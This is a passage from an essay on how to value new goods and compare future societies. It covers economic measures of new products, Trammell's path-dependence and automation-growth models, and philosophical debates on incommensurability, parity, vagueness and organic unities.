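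Descriptions of better worlds can't settle what new goods are worth, because people tend to dislike the descriptions. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky surveyed several hundred people about various utopias, including some he wrote himself, and none averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He thinks utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, and alien because so much of what we value about our own lives is hard to name and so gets left out. For example, the community in B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* has a four-hour working day, free choice of work and plenty of time for music and chess. Nearly every sentence in a summary of the book describes an improvement, yet Karnofsky can't help picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis.

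People in the same survey were much happier with single improvements. Cold Takes lists an end to hunger, to violent conflict and to discrimination by race or gender, all of which scored at least 4.5. Respondents who read about an end to hunger could keep everything else they liked about the world, while those who read about a whole society had to fill the gaps in a few paragraphs of description with guesses. Yudkowsky's frightened Franklin, by contrast, was reacting to a real place. The low scores for whole societies are therefore weak evidence about what it would be like to live in them, and weak evidence that good parts make a bad whole, which would mean that separability fails.

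Some of the new goods in Cold Takes' attempt to avoid the trap are easier to picture. One is a "song" whose audience lives through fifty simulated years of another person's life, including a long marriage and its slow collapse. After the divorce, they walk into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right tune, and the song ends. A reader can see roughly why somebody might want this, but would struggle to say how many ordinary songs it was worth.

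### What people would pay

Economists mostly avoid Paul's problem by waiting until people have tried the new good, then looking at what they give up to get it. Diewert and Feenstra, in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, trace the standard method to John Hicks. He suggested treating a good that doesn't exist yet as if it were on sale at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy any. Inventing the good then amounts to a price cut. Economists can measure the benefit by taking the difference between the most the buyer would have paid for each unit and what they did pay, and adding up these differences across all units sold.

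Nobody observes the reservation price, so economists infer it from the demand curve, which shows how many units people would buy at each price. Diewert and Feenstra compare two ways to do this. Jerry Hausman extended the curve as a straight line until sales reached zero. Feenstra used a curve on which each 1% rise in price cuts sales by a constant percentage, so some people would buy at any price and the reservation price is infinite.

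Suppose a new gadget costs £100, a million people buy one, and a 1% price rise would cut sales by 3%. The straight line reaches zero sales at about £133 and gives a total benefit of about £17 million. Feenstra's kind of curve gives £50 million, which is finite because so few people would buy at very high prices. Both curves fit the observed sales, but they differ in how many people would have bought the gadget at prices no shop ever charged.

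Many new goods are free, so there are no purchases to study. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell describes GDP-B (B for "benefits"), a project that regularly surveys people about how much money they would accept to go without products such as free software. Their answers put a value on goods that have no price, but people are valuing the loss of something they already have. Anyone who weighs losses more heavily than gains will name a higher figure than the product would have been worth to them before they got used to it. People whose tastes the product has changed will judge it by their new tastes.

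### Goods that no amount of the old ones could replace

William Nordhaus proposed a related method for goods that do something new. We ask how much income a person would need, without the new good, to be as well off as they are with it. This is easy to answer for some goods, such as a loaf of bread twice the usual size, because people could have had the same benefit by buying two of the old loaves.

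For other goods, no such income exists. Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* imagines a society, named after the Mongol Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Each extra horse adds less to people's welfare than the one before, and welfare approaches a limit. If an ordinary life with medicine, books and telephones is already above that limit, no number of horses can match it. Trammell supposes that everybody gets more horses at once, so that the pleasure of being richer than one's neighbours doesn't affect the comparison. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the real case of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836, when no income could have bought him an antibiotic.

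Trammell's model has N equally priced goods and a total consumption of C, which people spread evenly. When C is large enough for people to want some of every good, welfare is

W = N × [1 − (C/N)^(1−η)] / (η − 1),

where η is a number above 1 that sets how quickly people tire of having more of the same thing. When η is 2, this simplifies to N − N²/C. With horses alone, N is 1 and welfare stays below 1 however large C becomes. With three goods and a total consumption of only 9, welfare is 2.

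The horses and the other goods in this model are complements, so more of one can't make up for the lack of another. Many growth models assume that goods can replace each other well enough for a large supply of old ones to provide any level of welfare. Such models typically understate how much growth improves people's lives, according to the abstract of another Trammell paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*. Some goods, like the loaves, surely are replaceable in this way, so the size of the error depends on how many new goods can't be replaced by more of the old ones.

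Interest rates might give a hint of what new goods are worth. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save, because extra money will then buy things they care less about, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. New goods weaken this effect by giving people something better to buy. In Trammell's model, the interest rate equals people's impatience plus η times the growth rate of consumption minus that of the range of goods, with the subtraction done first. Suppose impatience is 1%, η is 3 and consumption grows by 2% a year. With no new goods, the interest rate would be 7%. If it is 4% instead, then in the model the range of goods must be growing by 1% a year. Trammell doesn't claim that new goods fully explain such a gap. People also save because they expect to develop expensive habits, or because they expect their neighbours to get richer.

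### Adding up growth

So far each new good has had its own value. To say how much better off a society has become overall, economists usually use real consumption or real GDP, which measure growth after removing the effect of inflation. They calculate the growth rate g as a weighted average of how fast the quantity of each good is growing:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ.

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of good i and σᵢ is its share of all spending. If haircuts make up 20% of spending and people get 1% more of them, haircuts add 0.2% to real consumption. Statisticians then link these growth rates over the years into an index.

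Trammell sets out two conditions under which the index tracks welfare. Everyone must have the same preferences, and these must be homothetic, which means that people divide their budgets in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. We can then describe the preferences by a function U that doubles when the quantity of every good doubles. Shoppers buy each good until its price is proportional to the benefit of one more unit, so a good's share of spending shows how much U rises when its quantity rises. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, 1% more of it raises U by 0.2%. The index therefore grows at exactly the same rate as U. Since U depends only on what people have, the order in which they got it doesn't matter.

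Real people meet neither condition. The share of spending that goes to food falls from nearly all for a starving person to almost none for a billionaire. Inflation can also differ by income. Jaravel, in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, found that between 2004 and 2013 annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for American households earning over $100,000 a year than for those earning under $30,000, partly because firms introduced more new products for richer customers. Over nine years, that gap adds up to about 6%, so a single index must misstate inflation for at least one of these groups.

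Better surveys of new goods would not fix this. They would help us measure U better if everyone had the same homothetic preferences, but people don't, so there is no such U to measure.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell's simplest example begins with an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once quartets are well established, their number grows by 1% a year. Total welfare is the welfare from food plus the welfare from quartets, and each good provides

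u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (1 − θ),

where c is the amount consumed, θ is greater than 1, and c̄ is set so that consuming nothing gives zero. People can get only so much from one good, and ū is the limit. The simplest version has ū equal to 1 and θ equal to 2, which makes the formula c/(1 + c). One unit then provides half of the possible welfare and nine units provide 90% of it.

The table works through this version from a time when people have 9 units of food and 1 of quartets.

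| Years later | Food | Quartets | Welfare with quartets | Welfare from food alone | Measured growth with quartets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 103 | 1.6 | 1.61 | 0.99 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1,184 | 2.7 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.0% |

Measured growth would have stayed at 5% for the whole century without quartets, while welfare rose slowly towards 1 and never passed it. When quartets are available, people have just as much food, plus music, yet measured growth falls towards 1%. This happens because food becomes so plentiful that an extra unit is worth almost nothing. Its price collapses, nearly all spending goes to quartets, and average growth ends up close to the growth rate of quartets.

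Now suppose the quartets disappear again. To keep the arithmetic simple, in the next table the quartets stay at 1 unit while they exist, and food grows from 9 to 99 units, which takes about 49 years at 5% a year. The index starts at 100 and is updated with every small change in quantities and spending shares.

| | Food | Quartets | Welfare | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 100 |
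| Quartets arrive | 9 | 1 | 1.40 | 904 |
| Food grows | 99 | 1 | 1.49 | 1,221 |
| Quartets disappear | 99 | 0 | 0.99 | 13 |
| Food grows and quartets never existed | 99 | 0 | 0.99 | 1,100 |

The last two rows describe people with identical goods, including eleven times as much food as at the start. Yet the index has risen to eleven times its starting value in one row and fallen by 87% in the other. When quartets arrived, food still took a sizable share of spending, so their arrival multiplied the index by only 9. By the time they left, people were spending almost everything on them, so their departure divided the index by 94. Economists have known about this effect, called path dependence, for decades, but Trammell thinks far too many of them have forgotten it.

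The same thing can happen to anyone who judges a long transformation step by step. Suppose each generation estimates how much the latest changes have improved or worsened things, weighting each good by its importance at the time, and historians later add up the results. Their total may depend on the order in which goods came and went. Two societies could end up with the same goods, people and values, and the historians could still conclude that one had made great progress and the other had suffered a disaster.

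The welfare column avoids this because it compares the start and the end directly, using one value function for both. A conservative about value might object that a society that has lost its quartets is worse off than one that never had any, because something worth preserving has gone. If so, the loss should be entered separately and justified on its own. The fall from 1,100 to 13 comes from how the index combines spending shares, not from any obligation to preserve quartets.

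### More goods and slower growth

With more goods, the connection between growth and welfare can reverse. Trammell supposes that food grows by 5% a year, quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. In the long run, nearly all spending goes to the good that grows most slowly, so a society that invents the first n goods and then stops will grow by 5/n% a year. After a century at those rates, an economy with one good would have grown about 130-fold, one with two goods about 12-fold, and one with five goods less than 3-fold. But inventing more goods always makes people better off, so in this example the better futures are the ones with lower growth.

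This looks contrived, because some recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than old goods like musical performances. But Trammell suggests that more variety might still slow growth. If a fixed number of researchers divide their time equally among n goods, each good gets 1/n of the effort and may improve only 1/n as fast. New goods may also improve slowly at first when producers learn mainly by producing.

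Ordinary statistics in such a world would look normal. Countries with higher GDP would still be richer, boom years would be better than slumps, and later centuries would be better than earlier ones. People trust GDP because of these comparisons, but none of them compares one possible future with another. Romer (1993), in *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions*, suggested that economists neglected new goods partly because taking them seriously implies that the present world is the result of a long string of chance outcomes, which people resist accepting.

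Even explosive progress in every single good can leave growth steady. Trammell's most extreme model has an endless line of goods. Good n becomes free and unlimited at time n, and before that its price equals the time left to wait. The benefit from x units of a good is 1 − e^(−x), so each good can provide at most 1 unit of welfare, and people always have a budget of ¼. If i is the time until a good becomes free, it works out that people buy −ln(i) units of it when i is below 1 and none when i is above 1. Two quantities then move in opposite directions:

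- The good's weight in total spending is −4i ln(i), which falls to zero as the good approaches the moment when it becomes free.
- The growth rate of its quantity is −1/(i ln(i)), which becomes infinite at the same moment.

Their product is always 4, so measured growth is a constant 400% a year. Welfare meanwhile rises by 1 unit a year, because one more unit of goods becomes free. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, and nobody spends money on making more, because readers have moved on to new books that are still scarce. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, likewise explains steady GDP growth with a constant number of new goods in each period, and tracks their prices and quantities after they appear.

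### Growth after full automation

Many forecasters expect enormous GDP growth once machines can do everything, and the argument is simple if preferences are homothetic. If each robot can build A robots a year, and society puts a share s of its output into building more, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A. To suggest how large A could become, Trammell points to octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Robots with a long supply chain might multiply even faster, because an octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself.

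People might not want much more of what the robots make, however. In an earlier post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell describes an economy with one good that grows by 2% a year. Full automation arrives and makes a second good possible. Growth jumps to 30% for fourteen years, and by the end of that period the new good takes 66/67 of spending. After that, output of the old good doubles every year while output of the new one stays flat. Because the old good is only 1/67 of spending, measured growth is 100%/67, or about 1.5%. That is lower than before automation, although everyone is vastly better off.

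One commenter replied that this was just Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of total spending. The second good could have existed all along without anyone wanting it until they had plenty of the first. In that case the slowdown comes from people's preferences and has no special connection with automation, so the past should be a reasonable guide to the future. The commenter expected fast growth as long as some people had unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies.

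Trammell agreed that the mechanism was Baumol's, but pointed out that economists usually apply it to things only humans can make, such as handmade crafts, which his example doesn't need. He also thought that a technology powerful enough to automate everything would probably change which goods people invent, as well as producing the old ones faster, so it would be no coincidence if preferences and productivity shifted together. He revised the post's title to make clear that the result depended on new goods as well as automation. He claimed that growth could slow in this way, but said he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the direct boost from automation.

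Another suggestion in the comments was to value everything at the prices of some fixed year, which would at least remove the path dependence. Trammell objected that a cheap way of making caviar and a car that ran on it could make GDP at this year's prices grow enormously without changing the world much. He now doubts that any single index is adequate. Energy use could measure how fast civilisation is consuming its resources. For living standards, he and Chad Jones are working on a measure that uses interest rates and how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death.

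His own forecast, from August 2026, is very wide. If machines produce everything, he thinks a natural central guess is that growth would peak at six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate. But he gives a one in four chance that the peak would be less than ten times today's rate, and another one in four that it would be more than a trillion times. He also gives about a one in three chance that, before growth rises even tenfold, spending gets stuck on something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch. Combined with the chance of a low peak, this gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate. If beaches were the obstacle, a government could restore explosive growth by banning beach rentals.

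## Whether different goods can be put on one scale

With averaged weights, the three-good future scores 15, with 6 points from friendship and 9 from shared thought. Adding these assumes that a point of friendship is worth the same as a point of shared thought. It also assumes that the gaps between the numbers show how much the amounts differ, which they wouldn't if 8, 6 and 0 only ranked the three amounts.

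A sum also needs weights that stay the same when someone describes the options differently. Suppose a committee lists friendship, craft and shared thought, gives each equal weight, and scores the future at 18 and the present at 14. It then splits craft into making things and mending them, and gives the present 6 points for each and the future none. The present now leads by 20 to 18, although nothing about either period has changed. To avoid this, the committee would have to divide craft's weight between the two new entries, so it would need to know what craft was worth before it wrote the list.

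### A common unit and a ranking

Two goods are incommensurable if no common unit can measure both. Incomparability is a more serious failure, in which there is no true answer to how two things compare. Philosophers often use the words interchangeably, which makes it easy to assume that goods without a common unit cannot be compared.

Ruth Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurability traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who found that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a regular pentagon. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is about 1.6 times as long as the side. Values can be like this too, since one act can be kinder than another without being kinder by any particular number of units.

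The same point applies to whole periods of history. The philosopher John Gray argued that incommensurability rules out progress or decline from one tradition to another. Parfit (1991) replied that great figures from very different traditions can be roughly comparable to each other and still clearly better than lesser ones. A future with magnificent shared thought and many friends would surely be better than a present whose only good was one poorly made stool. Chang calls cases like this nominal-notable comparisons, because they compare a very poor example of one good with an excellent example of another. Such cases are easy to find, so few pairs of goods can be incomparable in every amount.

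Chang adds that things can only be compared in some particular respect. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, for example, even though the two are supposed to be impossible to compare. Some disputes about the future may arise only because one person is asking which period is fairer and another is asking which is happier. Agreeing to compare the periods "overall" removes that confusion, but it doesn't settle how much each consideration should count.

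The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that for some goods, even looking for a common unit is a mistake. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz held that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He didn't mean that companionship is worth more than money, which would imply that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. If he is right, people in a future who put a price on their friends would have less friendship than they thought. But his point is about people inside a relationship. A historian comparing two societies can weigh friendship against craft without damaging either, because the comparison doesn't require anyone to trade away a friend.

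### The small-improvement argument

Even without a common unit, one period might be better than the other, or the two might be equally good. Raz argued that sometimes neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. His example was a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The argument also applies to a present and a future when a thoughtful, well-informed judge cannot say which is better.

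1. The present is neither better nor worse than the future.
2. The present with one extra public holiday a year would be better than the present as it is.
3. The present with the extra holiday would still not be better than the future.
4. If the present and the future were equally good, anything better than the present would also be better than the future. Steps 2 and 3 rule this out, so they are not equally good.
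5. The present is therefore not better than the future, not worse, and not equally good.

No value function can reproduce these judgements, because either two scores are equal or one is higher. If the present and the future both scored 12, adding the holiday would give the present the higher score.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a version that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of a particular pair. She compares careers and adds a dollar at a time to one salary, but the argument works just as well for a row of futures that differ only in shared thought, each with one minute a year more than the one before. The present is better than the first future and worse than the final one. It is hard to believe that a single minute could turn a future worse than the present into a better one, so at least one future in between must be neither better nor worse than the present. If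 that future were exactly as good as the present, half a minute more would make it better and half a minute less would make it worse, so a single minute could turn a worse future into a better one after all.

Chang's argument looks like the old puzzle about baldness. If losing one hair never makes a man bald, then a man who loses all his hairs one by one never becomes bald. Chang denies that her argument has the same fault, but other philosophers think the resemblance explains the whole problem.

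### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is ignorance. Perhaps one period is better, or they are exactly equal, and the judge can't tell. Chang replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You can know that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. This is a good reply for drinks, but it doesn't apply to the three-good future, because nobody in the present has experienced shared thought. Ignorance must explain at least part of a present-day judge's hesitation. If it explains all of it, there is a correct verdict, and the sensible response is to look for evidence and use probabilities in the meantime.

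Someone who had lived in both periods might still hesitate to say which was better. Raz's explanation was incomparability, which would mean that the future is neither better nor worse, and that the two are not equal. Further research would not help. Raz thought people could still choose either option with good reason, and the economist Amartya Sen likewise requires only that they avoid any option that is worse than another. Chang thinks a justified choice needs more than this. For example, if the judge of a piano competition can't compare two pianists' musical talent, pointing out that one of them played a favourite piece by Chopin doesn't justify giving her the prize.

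According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anderson holds that a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false. She thinks it would be foolish and boring to rank every work of art by its aesthetic value. On her view, there may be no answer to whether the present is better than a distant future that nobody can bring about or prevent. People who can influence which future comes about have a use for the comparison, so they still face the question of whether it can be made.

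Chang's own explanation is that two things can compare in a fourth way, besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls parity. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, and that neither is more creative than the other. Then imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one, Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one small change could make two comparable artists incomparable. Working back up the series, she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, and that they are on a par. This argument also relies on tiny steps that supposedly never matter, so anyone who distrusts the row of futures should distrust it too.

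If the present and the future are on a par, they are broadly similar in value but very different. Chang thinks people can then create a new reason to choose one option by committing to it. A society that committed itself to craft, for example, would gain a new reason to keep it.

John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks that "better" is a vague word, like "redder". Pure red is redder than a reddish orange and bluish purple is not redder than it, but some colours between pure red and bluish purple are borderline. We could make "redder" precise by choosing a shade at which to draw the line. A claim is definitely true if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line, and borderline if its truth depends on where we draw it.

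Broome's main case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime France between looking after his mother and trying to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Going is definitely better if the journey is easy and he would be very useful there, and staying is definitely better if the journey is so dangerous that he will probably fail. Many versions in between are borderline. In the three-good example, each set of weights can serve as one precise meaning of "better". The future is better on some sets and worse on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that it is better.

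### Choices made one after another

Incomparability, parity and vagueness have similar implications for a single comparison, since on all three the future is not definitely better. Their implications differ when a society has more than one chance to choose. Suppose a society declines to move to a future with 13 units of shared thought. A decade later, that option is gone, and the society moves to an otherwise identical future with 12 units. If neither future was better or worse than the present, both decisions look permissible, even though together they leave the society with one unit less than it could have had.

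Broome argues that vagueness explains this best. Each precise meaning of "better" gives a complete ranking, and each ranks 13 units above 12. So on each meaning, either the future with 13 units beats the present or the present beats the future with 12. The society therefore definitely made a mistake, even if the question of when has no answer. The future with 13 units also has a stronger claim than the future with 12 to be better than the present, because it beats the present on every set of weights on which the other does, and on a few more. Broome thinks incomparability doesn't give us such degrees.

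Someone who believes in parity could say that the society should have stood by its first commitment. Broome answers that people can drift into a choice without committing themselves to anything, and that their commitments may be hard to weigh against their other values. One could also accept that the society ended up worse off than it might have been but deny that it did anything wrong, as Broome once did. His case for vagueness is good, but it persuades only those who are sure that the society made a mistake. He also used to rely on a more formal argument, but has since accepted Luke Elson's counterexample to its main principle. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the more modest claim that the argument it is named after can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, which seems right.

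### How large a gain would settle it

A small improvement to one option may not settle which option is better, even when a large one would. Chang accepts that two careers can be on a par and that one will become better than the other if its salary rises enough. We can use the weights in the three-good example to work out how large an improvement is needed.

Suppose friendship always has a weight of 1, while any weight c from 0.25 to 1 is reasonable for craft and any weight w from 0.5 to 1 is reasonable for shared thought. If s is the amount of shared thought in the future, the present scores 8 + 6c and the future scores 6 + sw.

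- The future does worst when c is 1 and w is 0.5. It then scores 6 + 0.5s against 14, so it wins on all reasonable weights if s is more than 16.
- It does best when c is 0.25 and w is 1. It then scores 6 + s against 9.5, so it loses on all reasonable weights if s is less than 3.5.

If the amount is between 3.5 and 16, the verdict depends on the weights. The actual amount is 12, so the verdict would still depend on them after adding one more unit. Adding four would make the two periods equal on the weights least favourable to the future, and adding more than four would make the future better on all the weights. Two extra units of friendship would have the same effect as those four, because everyone gives friendship full weight. It can therefore sometimes be easier to make a future clearly better by keeping what people already agree on than by adding more of what they dispute.

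These figures depend heavily on which weights count as reasonable. If a weight of 0.1 for shared thought were reasonable, the future would need more than 80 units to win on every set of weights, and if zero were reasonable, no amount would be enough. Chang also allows that some options remain on a par however much the quantity increases, as may happen when each step makes a population much larger and everyone in it slightly worse off.

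### Building a scale from gambles

The gamble method that Forethought uses gives a number to a whole future without needing a unit for the goods in it. A judge compares a guarantee of that future with a gamble that has some chance of the best feasible future, and adjusts the chance until the two are equally good. A judge who prefers the gamble at 60% and the guarantee at 40% would try 50% next. If the two are equally good at 50%, the future is worth half as much as the best one. On this scale, a rise from 10% to 20% of the best future's value is worth as much as a rise from 45% to 55%.

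John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single scale exists for anyone whose ranking of guaranteed outcomes and gambles satisfies four axioms.

- **Completeness.** For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
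- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

The value of a gamble is then the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a gamble gives a chance p of outcome A and otherwise leads to B,

V(gamble) = pV(A) + (1 − p)V(B).

Once we have chosen the numbers for extinction and the best feasible future, all the others follow.

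Each of the axioms can be disputed. Continuity, for example, implies that some small enough risk of extinction is worth taking to move from a happy society to the best feasible one, and some people would refuse any such risk. But completeness matters most here, because it rules out the conclusion of the small-improvement argument before anyone looks at a case. If neither the present nor the future is better, completeness implies that they are equally good. The present with an extra holiday must then be better than the future, which contradicts step 3. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to give up one of the judge's opinions, and the axioms don't show which one is wrong or why.

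Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argue that rankings must be complete because our concepts or language leave no room for failures of comparison. On one argument of this kind, it is a matter of logic that, of any two things, one is at least as good as the other, and the same is true of "tall", "red" and every other comparative word. If this is right, the judge in the small-improvement argument has made a mistake. Forethought doesn't try to settle the matter, so its conclusion that most plausible moral views make the best futures hard to reach applies only to views with complete rankings.

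Offering more gambles won't help a judge who really cannot rank the two periods. Such a judge might prefer the present to any gamble with less than a 20% chance of the best feasible future, prefer the gamble if the chance is above 40%, and have no answer in between. We could record the present's value as a range from 0.2 to 0.4 and call one outcome better than another only if its whole range is higher. But an extra public holiday might raise the range only to 0.21 to 0.41. The two ranges would overlap, so we could not say that the present with the holiday was better than the present without it. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* includes a proof that ranges of this kind cannot represent parity.

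Incomplete rankings also make it harder to choose under uncertainty. Caspar Hare devised a puzzle that applies well to the present and the future. Under one policy, a coin toss decides whether people get the present or the future, and they get an extra holiday either way. Another policy uses the same toss with the results swapped and offers no holiday. The first policy seems better because it guarantees the holiday. Yet however the coin lands, its result is not better than the other policy's, since a holiday isn't enough to rank either the present or the future above the other. Hare thinks we should take the policy with the holiday, but philosophers remain divided.

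### Profiles and partial rankings

Wlodek Rabinowicz points out that things without a common measure might still be described numerically, for example by a list of numbers instead of a single one. In the three-good example, the present would be (8, 6, 0) and the future (6, 0, 12). We could then call one period better only if it scores higher under every reasonable weighting of the goods, and otherwise leave the two unranked.

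Rabinowicz also gives an account of value that supports this rule. On this account, one thing is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is rational to prefer either one. Present people could then prefer the present, and future people the future, without either group being mistaken.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies similar ideas to economies in which machines can do most intellectual work. Ruan defines value as a lasting contribution to people's ability to flourish. An assessment mainly produces a profile of people's physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, their control over their own lives, and the resilience of their institutions. Decision-makers may calculate a single score for a particular purpose but must publish its weights. A ranking is robust if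 it holds across plausible weights, and Ruan accepts that some options will stay unranked.

Ruan's worked example compares two firms that use identical AI systems to halve the hours of human work needed for each unit of output. One lays people off quickly and gives most of the gains to shareholders. The other shares the profits, shortens the working week and lets staff help redesign their jobs. The second firm does better on all seven points of comparison, from financial security to planetary impact, so it ranks higher whatever positive weights are used. The example shows how a profile can reveal differences that can't be seen from profit alone, but it doesn't test the theory on a case where each option is better in some way.

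The theory can settle some of those cases by setting floors. Above a minimum level of health, freedom or ecological stability, people may trade one good for another, but below it gains elsewhere can't make up for the shortfall. In the three-good example, a floor of 7 for friendship would rule out the future however much shared thought it offered, while a floor of 5 would make no difference. So the choice of floor can decide the verdict before anyone discusses weights. Ruan wants democratic and other public processes to set the floors, but people today would be setting them for people whose values may differ from theirs.

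The profile method can still produce a useful result without a floor. The next table adds the future in which accepting 7 units of shared thought keeps craft at 6.

| | Friendship, craft, shared thought | Score by present weights | Score by future weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | 8, 6, 0 | 14 | 9.5 |
| Future that drops craft | 6, 0, 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Future that keeps craft | 6, 6, 7 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

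The future that drops craft is unranked against both of the other options, because the two sets of weights disagree. The future that keeps craft ranks above the present on both sets of weights and on every mixture of them, because it has as much craft as the present and differs only in friendship and shared thought. On present weights, this ranking would reverse only if the loss of 2 points of friendship counted for more than 1.75 times its ordinary value. If all three options are available and losses don't get that much extra weight, people can therefore rule out staying as they are, even if they never agree on which future is better.

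## Adding, multiplying and capping value

With the averaged weights, the future that drops craft and the future that keeps it both score 15 in the three-good example. People who accept these weights might still prefer the future that has some of all three goods, in which case they aren't simply adding up weighted amounts.

They may still be adding in a broader sense. Tarsney and Thomas call a ranking of populations additive if we can get it by applying some function to each person's welfare and adding up the results. The function can be curved, and the same idea works for goods. Suppose x units of any good contribute x/(6 + x) points, so that the first 6 units are worth half a point and no amount is worth more than 1. The present then scores 1.07, the future that drops craft 1.17 and the future that keeps it 1.54. This rule rewards variety, but like every additive rule it is separable, meaning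 that what craft contributes depends only on the amount of craft and not on how much friendship there is.

### Wholes and their parts

G. E. Moore's *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903) is the classic source for the idea that values can depend on each other in this way. Moore called a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts, and philosophers now call such wholes organic unities. His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody ever sees it. Awareness doesn't seem to add much by itself, since being aware of something dull is worth hardly anything. But being aware of something beautiful is worth a great deal. If the object and the awareness were worth 1 point each and the whole were worth 20, the whole would be worth 18 points more than its parts combined.

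Moore insisted that the parts keep their own value inside the whole. He pointed out that two stones are two in number, but neither stone is two. Alternatively, awareness could be worth 19 points when its object is beautiful and 1 when it isn't. Both descriptions give a total of 20, but they differ on whether a part's value changes when the whole ends. If friendship survives without craft, Moore's method leaves the value of friendship unchanged and counts the end of anything the two formed together as a separate loss.

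A whole can also be worse than its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* describes Moore's view that pleasure is always good in itself, but that enjoying another's suffering forms a whole bad enough to cancel the value of the pleasure. Judging a happy future only by how much pleasure people have would therefore miss what they take pleasure in.

In the three-good example, craft and friendship might form a valuable whole when people make things for their friends. If that whole added 3.25 points to the present, the present would be as good as the future that drops craft. But this extra value needs an independent justification, just as Broome's redescriptions did. A list of 20 goods also contains 190 pairs, each a possible whole to consider. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle altogether.

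### The order of good and bad times

Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) applies Moore's warning to a person's life. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* argues against the simplest view, that a life's value is the sum of the values of its days. Suppose one life begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful old age, while another begins blissfully and slides into misery. If the four quarters of the rising life are worth 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of the declining life 8, 6, 4 and 2, both add up to 20. Velleman thinks most people would still call the rising life better. His argument works even if they're wrong, because their preference is plainly reasonable, and it wouldn't be if value were additive over time.

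Velleman argues against a reply that a defender of addition might make, that goods simply count for more when they come late. He imagines a politician who can have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties and knows nothing else about his life. The politician would probably not mind which. He would care if he knew that the later success would complete a long rise and the earlier one would come just before a fall. Winning an election after years of struggle would also improve his life in a way that winning the lottery and retiring would not, even if both made him equally happy from then on, because the election would make the struggle worthwhile.

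Velleman's other main case compares two lives. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce and a happy second marriage. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness with the same partner. The two lives are equally good day by day, but the person who divorced regards the ten years as wasted, while the person who stayed regards them as the foundation of later happiness. One could respond by adding "effort rewarded" to the list of goods. A life's value could then still be the sum of its different kinds of good, but not the sum of the values of its moments, because the reward for the effort isn't located in any one moment.

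The argument is harder to apply to a civilisation. A society that rises for a thousand years and one that declines for a thousand could contain the same centuries in opposite order, but nobody lives through all of either. Some people care about belonging to a story longer than their lives, as Strogatz does when he grieves for the old quest in mathematics. For them, the order of the centuries could affect the value of the history itself, whereas in Trammell's example of food and string quartets, order affects only an index of value.

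### Common-sense utopia

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a single flaw can remove most of a future's value. They start from what they call common-sense utopia, a society with a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise, and animals and artificial beings hardly suffer.

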